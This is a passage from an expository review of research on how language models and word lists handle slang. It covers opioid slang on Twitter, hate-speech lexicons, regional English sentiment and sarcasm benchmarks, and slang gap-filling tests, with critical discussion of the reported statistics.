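Kolla and colleagues' results don't quite support the claim in their abstract that dictionaries helped only static embeddings, the kind FastText produces. BERT had the largest gain in the table, with sentiment F1 rising by nine points, and BERTweet gained about three points of accuracy on hate speech. FastText improved in accuracy on sentiment and hate speech, but its sentiment F1 fell from 0.710 to 0.642. The 0.710 may be an error, since it is the highest sentiment F1 in the table but belongs to one of the weakest models by accuracy.

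The dictionaries helped unevenly. The researchers report one score per combination, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. In hate detection, with 2,000 test tweets, a one-point difference could easily be chance, though a three-point difference probably isn't.

The pretraining text made a bigger difference than the dictionaries. Without any dictionary, BERTweet beat BERT by 7 points of accuracy on sentiment, 5 on hate speech and 2 on offence.

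The new BERT trained on Urban Dictionary also raises doubts about what these tests measure. Kolla and colleagues asked the models to predict the hidden last word of "This place is amazing. It is …". BERTweet predicted "awesome", while the BERT trained on slang predicted a full stop. In a sentence about slapping someone, the slang-trained model predicted "and". Yet it classified tweets about as accurately as ordinary BERT. A model can apparently get a respectable score on these collections even if it has learned very little slang, perhaps because most of the tweets contain other clues.

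The researchers attribute the weak effect to each slang word occurring at most three or four times in the dictionary examples, too few to shape its embedding much. A dictionary gives rare and common words roughly equal space, which is more useful to a person looking up a rare word than to a network that learns by repetition.

### Adding slang words to the tokeniser

BERT's tokeniser split "lol" into "lo" and "l". Developers can add whole words to a tokeniser's vocabulary without changing the merge rules it has learned. Kolla and colleagues added the words of the Online Slang Dictionary to BERTweet's vocabulary, and the tokeniser then kept them whole.

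F1 fell from 0.674 to 0.606 on sentiment, from 0.802 to 0.762 on hate speech and from 0.675 to 0.635 on offence. The researchers write only that performance did not improve.

They don't explain the fall, but a likely reason is that a newly added token starts with an embedding that hasn't been pretrained. The fragments it replaces may fit the word badly, but their embeddings were trained on hundreds of millions of tweets, and the model has learned something about combining them. Replacing them with a new token discards that training, and a few dictionary sentences can't make up for it. So although splitting a word does harm its representation, keeping it whole only helps if the model is then trained on many examples of it.

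### Five kinds of error

Kolla and colleagues also read tweets the models had misclassified and sorted the causes into five groups. They give no counts, so the relative importance of the groups is unknown.

- The tokeniser split unfamiliar words such as "snatched" and "bae", which often carried the key information in the tweet.
- Some tweets consisted mostly of web links, and the models had no access to the linked pages.
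- Words such as "sick" and "cold" had both a slang and a standard sense. "Woke" was harder still, because it can be praise or mockery depending on who writes it.
- Writers varied the spelling, as in "wazzzup", "wassup" and "sup", or stretched a word for emphasis, as in "heyyyy".
- Some of the human labels were wrong or disputable. Kolla and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators disagreed on 25 to 35 per cent of sentiment labels even in high-quality collections.

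A dictionary helps little with most of these problems, because it can't be used to open links or correct labels, and no editor can list every stretched spelling.

### Why a word list fails on "smack"

"Smack" is an old name for heroin and also an ordinary word for a slap. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) examined a random 1 per cent sample of Twitter from September 2022, about 100 million tweets, and found 5,895 that contained "smack". One of the researchers read them all and found that only 28 were about opioids, the family of drugs that includes heroin and fentanyl.

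A word list can only include or exclude a word. If "smack" is on the list, the program collects all 5,895 tweets that contain it, of which 28 are relevant, for a precision of about 0.005. If the researchers leave "smack" off, the program finds none of the 28. It can't separate the relevant tweets from the rest because it checks only for the word, which they all contain.

A program that uses the rest of the tweet can do better, and a standard rule of probability shows how much the rest has to contribute:

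odds after = odds before × P(context | drug sense) / P(context | other sense)

Without context, the odds that a "smack" tweet is about heroin are 28 to 5,867, or about 1 to 210. If the tweet also contains "relapsed", and that word is 210 times as common in heroin tweets as in tweets about slapping, the odds become even. If the word is 2,100 times as common, the odds become ten to one in favor of heroin. Language models don't do this calculation explicitly, but any method that separates the two senses has to find evidence of that strength in the surrounding words.

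The same rule explains how context can reveal the meaning of an unknown term. If someone writes that a cousin is "six months clean off" something, a reader who has never seen its name can still infer that it is probably a drug.

This kind of ambiguity is also common outside drug slang. For a study of queer slang, *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) searched Urban Dictionary entries for 118 terms, including "bear", "tea" and "drag". In 1,833 of the 3,184 sentences they found (58 per cent), the term had an unrelated meaning, even though slang senses should be unusually frequent in a slang dictionary.

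### Four language models and six drug lists

Carpenter and colleagues compared word lists with four commercial language models: GPT-4 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Newer models have since succeeded all four. The researchers told each model that it was an expert on online slang, gave it a batch of tweets and asked it to reason step by step about whether each one referred to opioids. They then sent a second message asking for a one-word answer for each tweet: yes, no or unsure. They chose this procedure after testing variations with GPT-4 on 100 example tweets, where asking the model to reconsider its answers made the results worse.

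The opening task concerned three ambiguous words. "Fenty" can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. "Lean" can mean a drink containing codeine, but it is also an everyday verb and adjective. The table gives precision and recall for "fenty" and "smack", calculated from the published label counts.

| Method | "Fenty": precision | recall | F1 | "Smack": precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
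| Flag every tweet with the word | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Even the weakest result, Gemini's F1 on "smack", is sixty times the list's. The precision figures for "smack" may also be too low, because the scoring counted tweets the annotator had marked "unsure" as unrelated to opioids. All of GPT-4's and GPT-5's false alarms were "unsure" tweets, as were seven of Claude's eight and 25 of Gemini's 45.

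The result for "lean" is less certain. There were over 57,000 "lean" tweets, so the researchers ran only GPT-4 on them. The annotator checked every tweet GPT-4 flagged but only a sample of about 1,300 that it rejected, and seven of that sample were about the drug. On the checked tweets, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.63. If it missed tweets at the same rate among the unchecked ones, it overlooked about 300 more, and its true recall was closer to 0.36. An estimate based on seven tweets could easily be off by a factor of two, but 0.84 is almost certainly too high.

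For the next task, the researchers stopped using the chosen words and took tweets by 1,628 people in New York and California, without filtering for drugs. The annotator labelled 4,062 of these tweets and found 114 about opioids. The researchers compared the models with six published lexicons, one from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and five from research groups.

The best lexicon, which the study calls the Graves lexicon, found 44 of the 114 tweets with five false alarms, for a precision of 0.898, a recall of 0.386 and an F1 score of 0.540. GPT-5 found 85 with 22 false alarms, for a precision of 0.794, a recall of about 0.75 and an F1 of 0.769. Gemini had the highest recall of any method, 0.965. F1 ranged from 0.544 to 0.769 across the four models and from 0.080 to 0.540 across the lexicons.

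The lexicons missed some standard drug terms as well as slang. One tweet warned about "illicit fentanyl" and the "opioid epidemic", and two lexicons, including the DEA's, missed it because they contain neither "fentanyl" nor "opioid". Another tweet mentioned "norcos", pills containing the opioid hydrocodone, which only one of the six lexicons covered. All four models labelled both tweets correctly. They also agreed that a tweet mentioning "actavis" was about opioids, though the annotator had marked it unrelated. The researchers then found that Actavis used to make a codeine cough syrup, the main ingredient of lean, and concluded that the models were probably right.

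The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers chose which tweets to label partly by GPT-4's answers. The annotator read every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged or doubted, but only samples of the rest. An opioid tweet that GPT-4 rejected was therefore less likely to enter the test, which inflates GPT-4's measured recall. Second, the test treated one person's labels as correct. When a second person labelled 2,000 of the tweets, the kappa between the two was 0.56, or 0.69 after "unsure" was merged with "no".

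The comparison was also only against word lists. Other groups have trained classifiers on hand-labelled drug posts, but Carpenter and colleagues write that neither the code nor the training data for any of them is public. How well a fine-tuned BERT would have handled "smack" is unknown.

### Invented slang

A common objection to language models is that they too will go out of date, because they can't recognise slang that arose after their training. Carpenter and colleagues tested this by inventing slang. They took eight ambiguous terms, including "blues" and "oxy" (both names for oxycodone), "tar" (heroin) and "H". For each term they collected ten tweets about opioids and ten about something else, 160 in all. They then replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon in both sets of tweets.

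On the original tweets, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. With the invented slang, they averaged 0.784 accuracy, 0.981 precision, 0.587 recall and 0.712 F1. The DEA lexicon's recall dropped to 0.10, and the tweets it still matched contained some other listed word.

The models still found, on average, about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets, and hardly ever raised a false alarm. They needed the word itself to catch the other 33, because the rest of the text gave too little context to make the meaning clear.

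Pokémon names are an imperfect stand-in for new slang. They were certainly in the models' training data, so the test used familiar words in an unfamiliar sense, and a name from a children's game may stand out in a tweet about overdoses. Some of the original tweets also came from the set the researchers had used to tune the instructions. A recall of 0.59 is still far higher than a lexicon can achieve. A few recovered examples might be enough for a researcher to notice a new term and search for it, which is the use Carpenter and colleagues suggest.

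### Attaching background facts to a post

Developers can combine a lexicon with a model by attaching the relevant entries to the text that the model processes. Halevy (2023), in *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection*, tried this with antisemitic tweets. The knowledge base, KnowledJe, contains 618 entries taken from four Wikipedia articles, covering events, places, people, publications, organisations and slurs. A program searched each tweet for the names of entries and placed the matching descriptions in front of it. SEDO, the pandemic system's matrix, instead adjusted embeddings and left the text unchanged.

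The test collection had 4,630 tweets, 380 of them antisemitic. Halevy trained two classifiers with and without the added text, five times each. Adding the text raised mean F1 from 0.321 to 0.336 for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, but lowered it from 0.680 to 0.657 for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The gains of "6% to 20%" reported in the paper's introduction match the three logistic-regression runs that improved, but the other two runs got worse.

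Halevy lists nine tweets that a classifier got right only when trained with KnowledJe. One contained a slur, and the program had added its definition. The program had found no match in the other eight and added nothing to them, so added facts didn't correct those. The corrections may have been a side effect of the altered training data, or chance.

It isn't clear why the stronger classifier did worse, and Halevy says the dataset is too small for firm conclusions. Part of the problem may be that the program attached entries by matching strings, which, like any word list, ignores context. A tweet that mentioned a year could have descriptions of that year's events added to the classifier's input, even if it had nothing to do with them. With only 380 hateful examples, DistilBERT had little opportunity to learn which additions to disregard.

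### Definitions in the prompt

Larger language models can use a definition without being trained on it. If the instructions contain "devo: devastated", attention lets those tokens change the contextual embedding of "devo" in the post that follows. The model repeats this computation for each post, and its weights do not change. One definition may therefore give the model a meaning that it could not learn from four sentences in a training set.

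Many Reddit communities keep glossaries of their own slang. In the community for George R. R. Martin's novels, "book!" marks a character as written in the books, so "book!Sansa" is distinct from the Sansa of the television series. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, collected 1,333 comments from 23 communities and had people mark whether each glossary term was used with its glossary meaning. They then tested four small open models, chosen for speed because they wanted to process about 100 million comments afterwards.

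Wang and colleagues gave four models one term at a time, with its definition and the comment in its surrounding conversation. Google's Gemma-4-E4B did best, with an F1 of 0.934. Its F1 fell to 0.840 when the models were given the community's whole glossary and asked which terms the comment used in their slang sense. Llama 3.1's score fell further, from 0.866 to 0.632. The researchers attribute the declines to the length of the input, since the models often added commentary when they should have returned a plain list.

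To fix this, they first ran an ordinary text search to find the glossary terms in each comment, and gave the model only those entries. After the model answered, another search removed any term that didn't occur in the comment. This process handled 10,000 comments in about four minutes on one graphics processor. However, the study didn't test the models without a glossary, so it is unclear how much of the 0.934 came from the definitions and how much the models could have inferred from the conversation.

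Denitto and Savoldi asked four models to define queer slang terms, using four versions of the prompt. The prompt gave either the term alone or the term with an example sentence, and it addressed the model as either a language expert or an expert on queer internet slang. Scores on two automatic measures of similarity to a reference definition hardly changed between versions, so the researchers checked 200 definitions by hand, 50 from each of two models for each of the two most different versions.

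| Model | Term alone, general prompt: correct | Term in a sentence, slang prompt: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 90% |

The remaining 10 per cent of Llama's answers in the second condition were partly correct. Given only the term, the models tended to give its everyday meaning. Claude defined "ace" as great skill, missing its use as short for "asexual", and took "fruity" to describe a taste or a voice. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" from the term alone, but both could when given a sentence containing it. Llama made subtler mistakes even with a sentence, such as describing "bi panic", a joking term for flustered attraction, as anxiety about a threat.

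Even with fifty correct answers out of fifty, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. The hand check also changed both the sentence and the prompt, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The slang prompt gives the model a lot of help by telling it that the term is queer slang. A moderation system that receives "that bear is cute" wouldn't have that information unless a lexicon flagged "bear" as possible queer slang. Some of the example sentences may also have been familiar, since in a test for memorised text Claude recognised the original wording of more than half of the sentences, all of which came from Urban Dictionary.

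### Rare senses remain hard

A model that has learned a word's slang sense will still misread the slang if it seldom selects that sense. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, 2026) covers 79 words with slang and standard senses. For ten of them, including "salty", "germ", "rodent" and "BMW", people labeled the sense of every occurrence, more than 12,000 in all, in American texts from 1980 to 2009 and tweets from 2010 to 2020. The standard senses came from the Oxford English Dictionary and the slang senses from three slang dictionaries.

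Their best overall system was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with a few worked examples in its instructions. Its accuracy was 0.77 on the oldest texts, 0.80 on the middle period and 0.83 on the tweets, and its F1, macro-averaged over the senses, was 0.49, 0.54 and 0.54 respectively.

Accuracy and average F1 can differ this much when one sense of a word is far more common than the other. Suppose "germ" means a microbe in 95 texts and an unpleasant person in 5, and a program labels every one "microbe". Its accuracy is 0.95, but its F1 is 0.97 for the microbe and zero for the person, averaging 0.49. GPT-4o was certainly less crude than this program, but Aloraini and Batista-Navarro conclude that its high accuracy came largely from the common standard senses.

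The misread examples support this. GPT-4o took "germ" for a microbe in "Stop inviting that germ to every party", and read "salty" as a taste in a tweet about a friend who had snapped in a group chat. Two simpler systems got the second example right. The larger version of BERT had an accuracy of 0.77 on the tweets, lower than GPT-4o's, but its macro-averaged F1 of 0.66 was higher. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 750 artificial sentences for every sense, so rare senses were as frequent as common ones in its training. That may be why it chose the rare senses more readily.

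### The case for word lists

One advantage of word lists over models is cost. Carpenter and colleagues searched 100 million tweets for "fenty", "smack" and "lean", and paid to run a commercial model only on the roughly 63,000 that matched. They say they filtered the tweets to avoid the cost of running the model on the whole sample, which was over a thousand times larger.

A list is also easy to inspect and repair. Anyone can see why the DEA lexicon missed the tweet about fentanyl and add the word in a few seconds. Nobody can correct a language model's reading of "germ" so directly. Lists also work very well for words with only one meaning. Four of the six drug lexicons had higher precision than any of the language models, and one raised no false alarms, though it found only about 6 of the 114 tweets. Missing that many may be acceptable to a researcher who needs a small, clean collection of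 drug posts.

Word lists achieve this kind of precision by leaving out ambiguous words, which include many of the words people use for drugs. Adding "smack" would have brought in 28 relevant tweets and 5,867 irrelevant ones. Updating a list is also slower than it looks, because somebody must first notice the new word. Halevy writes that knowledge bases of hateful language need frequent updates. The people who do this work may stop, and one of the community lexicons from which Denitto and Savoldi took their definitions had closed by the end of July 2026.

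People who trade drugs or post abuse also create slang by using innocent words to get past filters. Kolla and colleagues point out that users may change their slang in response to moderation. Adding a term to a list can therefore hasten its replacement.

These arguments apply when the final decision rests on the list alone. In the Reddit study, the glossary supplied only candidate terms and their definitions, and a small model determined from the conversation whether each one applied. This keeps costs down and lets the glossary's editors see and correct the definitions given to the model. But a post with no listed term never reaches the model, so the glossary still limits recall. Wang and colleagues note that their glossaries contain mostly slang that had already caught on. To find the rest, somebody would have to run a model on unfiltered posts from time to time, as Carpenter and colleagues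 did with the tweets from New York and California, and add the new terms to the glossary.

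## Sentiment, sarcasm and slang in Australian, British and Indian English

None of the experiments with slang dictionaries and drug lists scored Australian, British or Indian writers separately, so they can't show whether a classifier works worse for people in one country than in another. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a collection of everyday texts from the three countries, each labelled as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. The sarcasm label matters for sentiment too, because "lovely weather" can be a complaint.

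Linguists often divide varieties of English into circles. Most speakers of an inner-circle variety, such as Australian or British English, have English as their first language. Speakers of an outer-circle variety, such as Indian English, usually speak at least one other language. Online comments in Indian English may therefore mix in Hindi, and their grammar can differ from standard English in ways that Australian and British grammar seldom does.

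### Reviews and Reddit comments from three countries

The researchers collected Google reviews of places in Australian, Indian and British cities, leaving out anything Google classed as a tourist attraction to avoid reviews by visitors. They kept only two-star and four-star reviews because these made a better test. In a trial, a small model told one-star from five-star reviews with an F1 of 0.96, but two-star from four-star reviews with an F1 of only 0.79. For Reddit, native speakers chose up to four subreddits per country, including "melbourne", "IndiaSpeaks" and "GreatBritishMemes", and the researchers sampled 3,000 comments from 2024 for each country.

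A British pub review may contain no recognisably British English. When an Indian and a British annotator guessed the origin of 300 texts, their kappa with the true origin was 0.41 and 0.34 respectively, and their kappa with each other was only 0.26. They agreed most often on the Indian texts. Many of the others evidently carry no sign of their country. One British review reads "Traditional friendly pub. Excellent beer", which a classifier can label positive without any knowledge of Britain. An average that includes such texts will understate the errors that slang causes in the texts that contain it.

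One native speaker per country labelled the texts and discarded those with no clear sentiment. Two of these three annotators also co-wrote the study. A second person for each country then relabelled 50 texts. Agreement between the two annotators (kappa) on sentiment was 0.61 for Australian, 0.79 for British and 0.65 for Indian texts. On sarcasm it was 0.47, 0.63 and 0.51.

The rate of agreement that a kappa of 0.47 represents depends on how common sarcasm is. About 30 per cent of the Australian texts are labelled "sarcastic". If both annotators used the label at that rate, they would agree on 58 per cent of texts by chance, and a kappa of 0.47 would mean they agreed on about 78 per cent, differing on 11 of the 50. With so few texts, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

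Srirag and colleagues consider the labels highly reliable, and note that an earlier study of dialogue from the television series Friends had a kappa of only 0.44 for sarcasm. But matching the agreement in earlier collections doesn't make the labels reliable. If two annotators differ over one Australian text in five, a classifier that agrees with one of them 95 per cent of the time has probably learned that person's habits as well as Australian sarcasm.

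### Scores of nine models

The nine models date from 2018 to 2024. Six are encoder models, three trained on English text (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) and three on text in many languages. The other three are decoder models, like GPT. They are Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Mistral Small (22 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model on texts from one country and tested it on other texts from the same country. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores, averaged over the nine models.

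| Test | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google reviews, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Reddit comments, sentiment | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Reddit comments, sarcasm | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

There is no sarcasm test on Google reviews because hardly any were sarcastic.

The overall gap between Australian and Indian English is 0.15, and two-thirds of it comes from the Google reviews. Srirag and colleagues describe these reviews as generally more formal than the Reddit comments, which contain more local expressions. If slang were the main cause, we would expect a larger gap on Reddit than in the reviews.

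Part of the gap on reviews looks like a training failure. Qwen, the largest model, averaged 0.82 on Reddit sentiment but only 0.45 on reviews. Three-quarters of the reviews are positive, so always answering "positive" would score 0.43. Qwen can't have failed equally in all three countries. If it had scored 0.45 on the Australian reviews, the other eight models would have needed perfect scores to bring the Australian average up to 0.94. Its failure must have been mostly on British and Indian reviews. It could explain most of the British shortfall but not the Indian one, because even if Qwen had scored zero on the Indian reviews, the other eight models would have averaged no more than about 0.72.

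The sarcasm scores give little reason to think that Indian sarcasm is harder for models than Australian sarcasm. F1 tends to fall as the label of interest gets rarer, and annotators marked 42 per cent of the Australian Reddit comments as sarcastic, 22 per cent of the British and 13 per cent of the Indian. A classifier that caught half of all sarcastic comments in every country and wrongly flagged a fifth of the rest would have a macro-averaged F1 of 0.65 on the Australian comments, 0.64 on the British and 0.60 on the Indian. The real scores come in the same order and are spread about as widely. Unreliable labels don't explain the low Indian scores, since annotators agreed slightly more on the Indian texts than on the Australian ones.

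Scores for sarcasm were low everywhere. Mistral and the multilingual BERT shared the best average, 0.68, although Mistral has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Gemma averaged 0.45, about what a program would get if it never answered "sarcastic". Encoder models averaged 0.74 across the tests and decoders averaged 0.67, and Srirag and colleagues conclude that encoders suit classification better. However, Mistral, a decoder, was the best or joint best model in all three tests, and Qwen's apparent breakdown accounts for more than half of the gap between the two averages.

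### Sarcasm that doesn't transfer

The researchers next fine-tuned Mistral on texts from one country and tested it on the other two. Changing the country made little difference for sentiment. For sarcasm, fine-tuning raised the score for the country that supplied the comments and clearly lowered it for the others. Srirag and colleagues take this as a sign that sarcasm depends on linguistic and cultural knowledge specific to each variety of English.

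That may be right, but a simpler cause probably contributes. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how often to answer "sarcastic". In the Australian training text, 42% of comments are sarcastic, compared with 13% in the Indian text. A model tuned to the Australian rate will label Indian comments sarcastic on too little evidence. To offset such imbalances, the researchers gave the rarer label extra weight when training the encoder models, but they describe no such weighting for decoders like Mistral. Repeating the test with the same percentage of sarcastic comments in each country's text would separate the two explanations.

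Fine-tuning on text from one source also did harm within a single country. Mistral without any fine-tuning judged sentiment better than a version fine-tuned on reviews and tested on Reddit comments, or fine-tuned on Reddit comments and tested on reviews. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand texts partly learns the writing habits of one website, and these can be as unhelpful on other sites as one country's habits are in another country.

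### What the misread texts contained

Srirag and colleagues read up to 30 of Mistral's errors for each country and test. They counted texts with local colloquialisms, texts with dialect features (mostly grammar), texts that made no sense without more context, and texts that mixed languages. A text could count in more than one category.

| | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors examined | 70 | 53 | 90 |
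| Local colloquialisms | 28 | 15 | 33 |
| Dialect features | 9 | 7 | 97 |
| Missing context | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Mixed languages | none | none | 8 |

Colloquialisms such as "gutted" and "devo" appeared at a rate of 40 per 100 errors for Australian English, 28 for British and 37 for Indian. One Australian example is addressed to "Hospo workers", people who work in hospitality. A British comment begins "Warra calm and coherent interview", where "warra" means "what a". An Indian comment includes "It means benstokes", apparently a reference to the English cricketer Ben Stokes. The mixed-language texts included "Bridge chori ho jaaega", which means "the bridge will get stolen" and is in Hindi except for the English word "bridge".

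The Indian errors contained 35 missing articles, as in "Kamal is playing cameo role", 22 missing pronouns, and phrases such as "quantity is very very less".

These counts show which features the misread texts contained, not necessarily what caused the misreading. A missing "a" before "cameo role" hardly obscures whether the writer liked the film. If Indian writers drop articles in most of their comments, most of the errors will contain dropped articles even if the omission does no harm. Similarly, suppose 40 per cent of the Australian errors contain a colloquialism. If 20 per cent of all Australian texts do, texts with colloquialisms are about 2.7 times as likely as others to be misread. If 40 per cent of all Australian texts do, they are no more likely to be misread. Srirag and colleagues counted features only in the errors, so either could be true. Counting the same features in a sample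 of correctly labelled texts would show which is.

### Asking a model what the writer implies

Developers can also change the instructions given to a model instead of training it further. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, drew on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Their method runs a language model twice. In the first run, the model summarises the text and answers six questions about it:

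- What does the text imply?
- What does it take for granted?
- What does the speaker hope to achieve?
- Is the tone positive or negative?
- Is the speaker pretending?
- How does the literal meaning differ from the implied one?

In the second run, the model receives this analysis, reconsiders it and decides whether the text is sarcastic.

This could help with an Indian comment in BESSTIE, "Coz we all have free internet." Taken literally, the comment is cheerful. Asking what it takes for granted reveals the assumption that everyone has free internet. That assumption is false, which suggests the comment is mocking.

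Lee and colleagues tested the method on tweets and on dialogue from films and television. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores (out of 100) for a plain instruction and for their method.

| Model | Tweets: plain | Tweets: six questions | Dialogue: plain | Dialogue: six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.2 | 83.2 | 65.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 44.5 | 77.7 | 45.0 | 54.7 |

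GPT-4o improved a lot, but Claude barely changed on tweets and got worse on dialogue. The researchers took the plain-instruction scores from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may come from changes in the models or the set-up. Their results table also probably contains a copying error, since it lists almost exactly the same scores for Claude and Llama under two rival methods. They warn that the method relies on what a model learned in pretraining and can't make up for cultural or linguistic norms that were rare in its training data.

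Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, adapted the method to regional English by having the model consider the writer's region. They also asked it to explain the sarcasm. They compared the method with four other ways of instructing two openly downloadable models, using Australian and Indian comments from BESSTIE and a collection of standard American English. The adapted method was better at both detecting and explaining sarcasm on all three collections, with p-values of 0.001 or less. Chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but p-values don't measure how large they are.

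The detection result has a serious limit. Every text in the test was sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would have scored 100 per cent. Questions about pretence and hidden meanings encourage a model to find sarcasm, so the method may also produce more false alarms, which this test couldn't detect. In practice, false alarms could outnumber correct ones. Among 1,000 comments like the Indian ones on Reddit, about 130 are sarcastic. A classifier that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the rest would raise 117 correct alarms and 174 false ones. The explanations are better evidence, because a model can't correctly explain a sarcastic text just by labelling it sarcastic.

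Some failures came from missing background knowledge, which reflection cannot supply. Singh and colleagues found that letting the model look things up reduced these failures. Iskandardinata, Christian and Suhartono (2025), in *Context-Aware Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting for Sarcasm Detection*, built such a system and tested it on both sarcastic and ordinary texts. A language model picks out the words that need explaining. The system then searches for them on Google, has the model clean up the results, and adds them to the six-question instructions. On Indonesian tweets, macro-averaged F1 rose by 9.87 per cent over the original method.

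The gains on English were smaller, 3.29 per cent on the tweets and 4.08 per cent on the dialogue, and came from a variant without web search. In that variant, a tagging program picks out proper nouns, and the model writes what it can about them from its training. This might help with "benstokes" if the program recognised it as a name, but the program would ignore "hospo" and "mardy" (a word from the English Midlands for sulky or given to moaning) because they aren't proper nouns. Web search is more promising for regional slang, provided that the model can identify the words it needs to look up. It might not look up "gutted", because the word also has a standard meaning.

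### Filling a gap with slang

Sarcasm tests mix vocabulary with tone, grammar and local knowledge. *Far Out*, a gap-filling test by Dilsiz and colleagues, concentrates on vocabulary. They began with 2,540 Australian and 940 Indian slang entries from Wiktionary and looked up definitions and example sentences on Urban Dictionary. One native speaker per country then removed everything wrong or irrelevant, leaving 313 Australian and 64 Indian phrases. Because the Urban Dictionary sentences might have been in the models' pretraining data, the researchers also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,492 short scenes that use the phrases.

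Models then had to restore the slang phrase removed from each text. Their accuracy averaged 0.02 when they could give any answer, and 0.04 when they were told that the answer was Australian or Indian slang. When they chose from four options, it averaged 0.49, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

The 0.02 comes from a very harsh measure. In one example, "we'll knock off at 11 for smoko", the model has to guess the missing last word, which means a tea or cigarette break on an Australian building site. "Lunch", "coffee" and "a break" would all make sense, but the scoring counts each of them as wrong. Many Australians would also fail to guess the exact word, and the researchers report no human scores for comparison. Encoder models such as BERT were further limited to filling a gap with a single token, so they couldn't return "amber fluid" (beer) or any word that their tokeniser splits, however well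 they processed the rest of the sentence.

The open test also removes the slang from the sentence before the model receives it. It measures whether a model would produce "smoko", while a sentiment classifier has to interpret the word. The four-option test is closer to that skill because the slang appears among the options, but a model can sometimes narrow the choice by grammar alone. In one item, somebody has been bitten by a blank, and the options are "mossie" (mosquito), "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". Only "mossie" and "gonski" could be nouns, so a model that could not interpret any of these words would still have an even chance of choosing correctly. If many items are like this, 0.49 is less impressive than it seems.

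Dilsiz and colleagues also had native speakers sort 120 wrong answers that the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 gave to the open question. For each country and source of text, they chose the 30 answers least similar to the right one. The counts in the table are totals across the two sources.

| Type of error | Missing slang | OLMo's answer | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal word for the same thing | "maggot bag" (meat pie) | "pie" | 5 | 8 |
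| General word in place of a regional one | "absolute unit" (very large person) | "behemoth" | 7 | 15 |
| Related but different idea | "bogan" (unsophisticated working-class person) | "heavy metal band" | 10 | 10 |
| Misread situation | "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock" (not very bright) | "more to this picture" | 11 | 16 |
| Unrelated or incoherent answer | "amber fluid" (beer) | "34" | 27 | 11 |

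The researchers stress that most errors preserve some of the meaning, and the answer "pie" for "maggot bag" does show some understanding of the sentence. Still, unrelated answers are the largest single group, with 38 of the 120, and half of the 38 came from the Australian sentences on Urban Dictionary. Selecting the worst answers makes unrelated ones look more common than they are among all errors.

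*Far Out* concludes that models struggle to produce slang "regardless of architecture or scale", but its evidence is too narrow to support that. The researchers ran all seven models on a laptop, compressed to fit its memory, and the largest was OLMo 2. Results differed widely even among these models. On the generated scenes with four options, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose correctly 59 per cent of the time for Australian slang and 80 per cent for Indian, compared with 39 and 41 per cent for OLMo. Larger models learn from more text and can retain more rare words, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very well on queer slang, though in an easier test.

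### Why Indian English came last in one test and ahead in the other

Indian English had the lowest scores in BESSTIE, but in *Far Out*, models chose the right Indian phrase 54 per cent of the time, ten percentage points higher than for Australian phrases. Dilsiz and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may contain more Indian slang, but they didn't test this. Differences between the two collections could explain much of the reversal.

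BESSTIE's Indian comments contain Indian grammar and sometimes Hindi, while most of the sentences in *Far Out* are scenes that Gemini wrote in fluent, conventional prose, with a single phrase missing. Any difficulty that Indian grammar causes a model therefore hardly arises in *Far Out*.

The Indian phrases may also have been easier. The native speaker kept only 64, including "prepone" (to bring an event forward). Anyone who knows "postpone" can work it out, and a model that processes words in fragments may also benefit from the resemblance. The form of "smoko" is less helpful. The Australian sentences on Urban Dictionary were also less predictable, with a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) of 702, compared with 407 for the Indian ones. A less predictable sentence gives a model less help in guessing the missing phrase, which may be why so many of OLMo's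 unrelated answers came from the Australian set.

The Indian lead isn't uniform. On the generated scenes it was 21 points for Qwen3 but one for OLMo. On the Urban Dictionary sentences, Llama 3.2 did slightly worse on Indian slang than on Australian, although there were only 77 Indian sentences. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can supply "prepone" correctly and still mislabel a review that says "quantity is very very less".

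### Detecting slang and guessing its country

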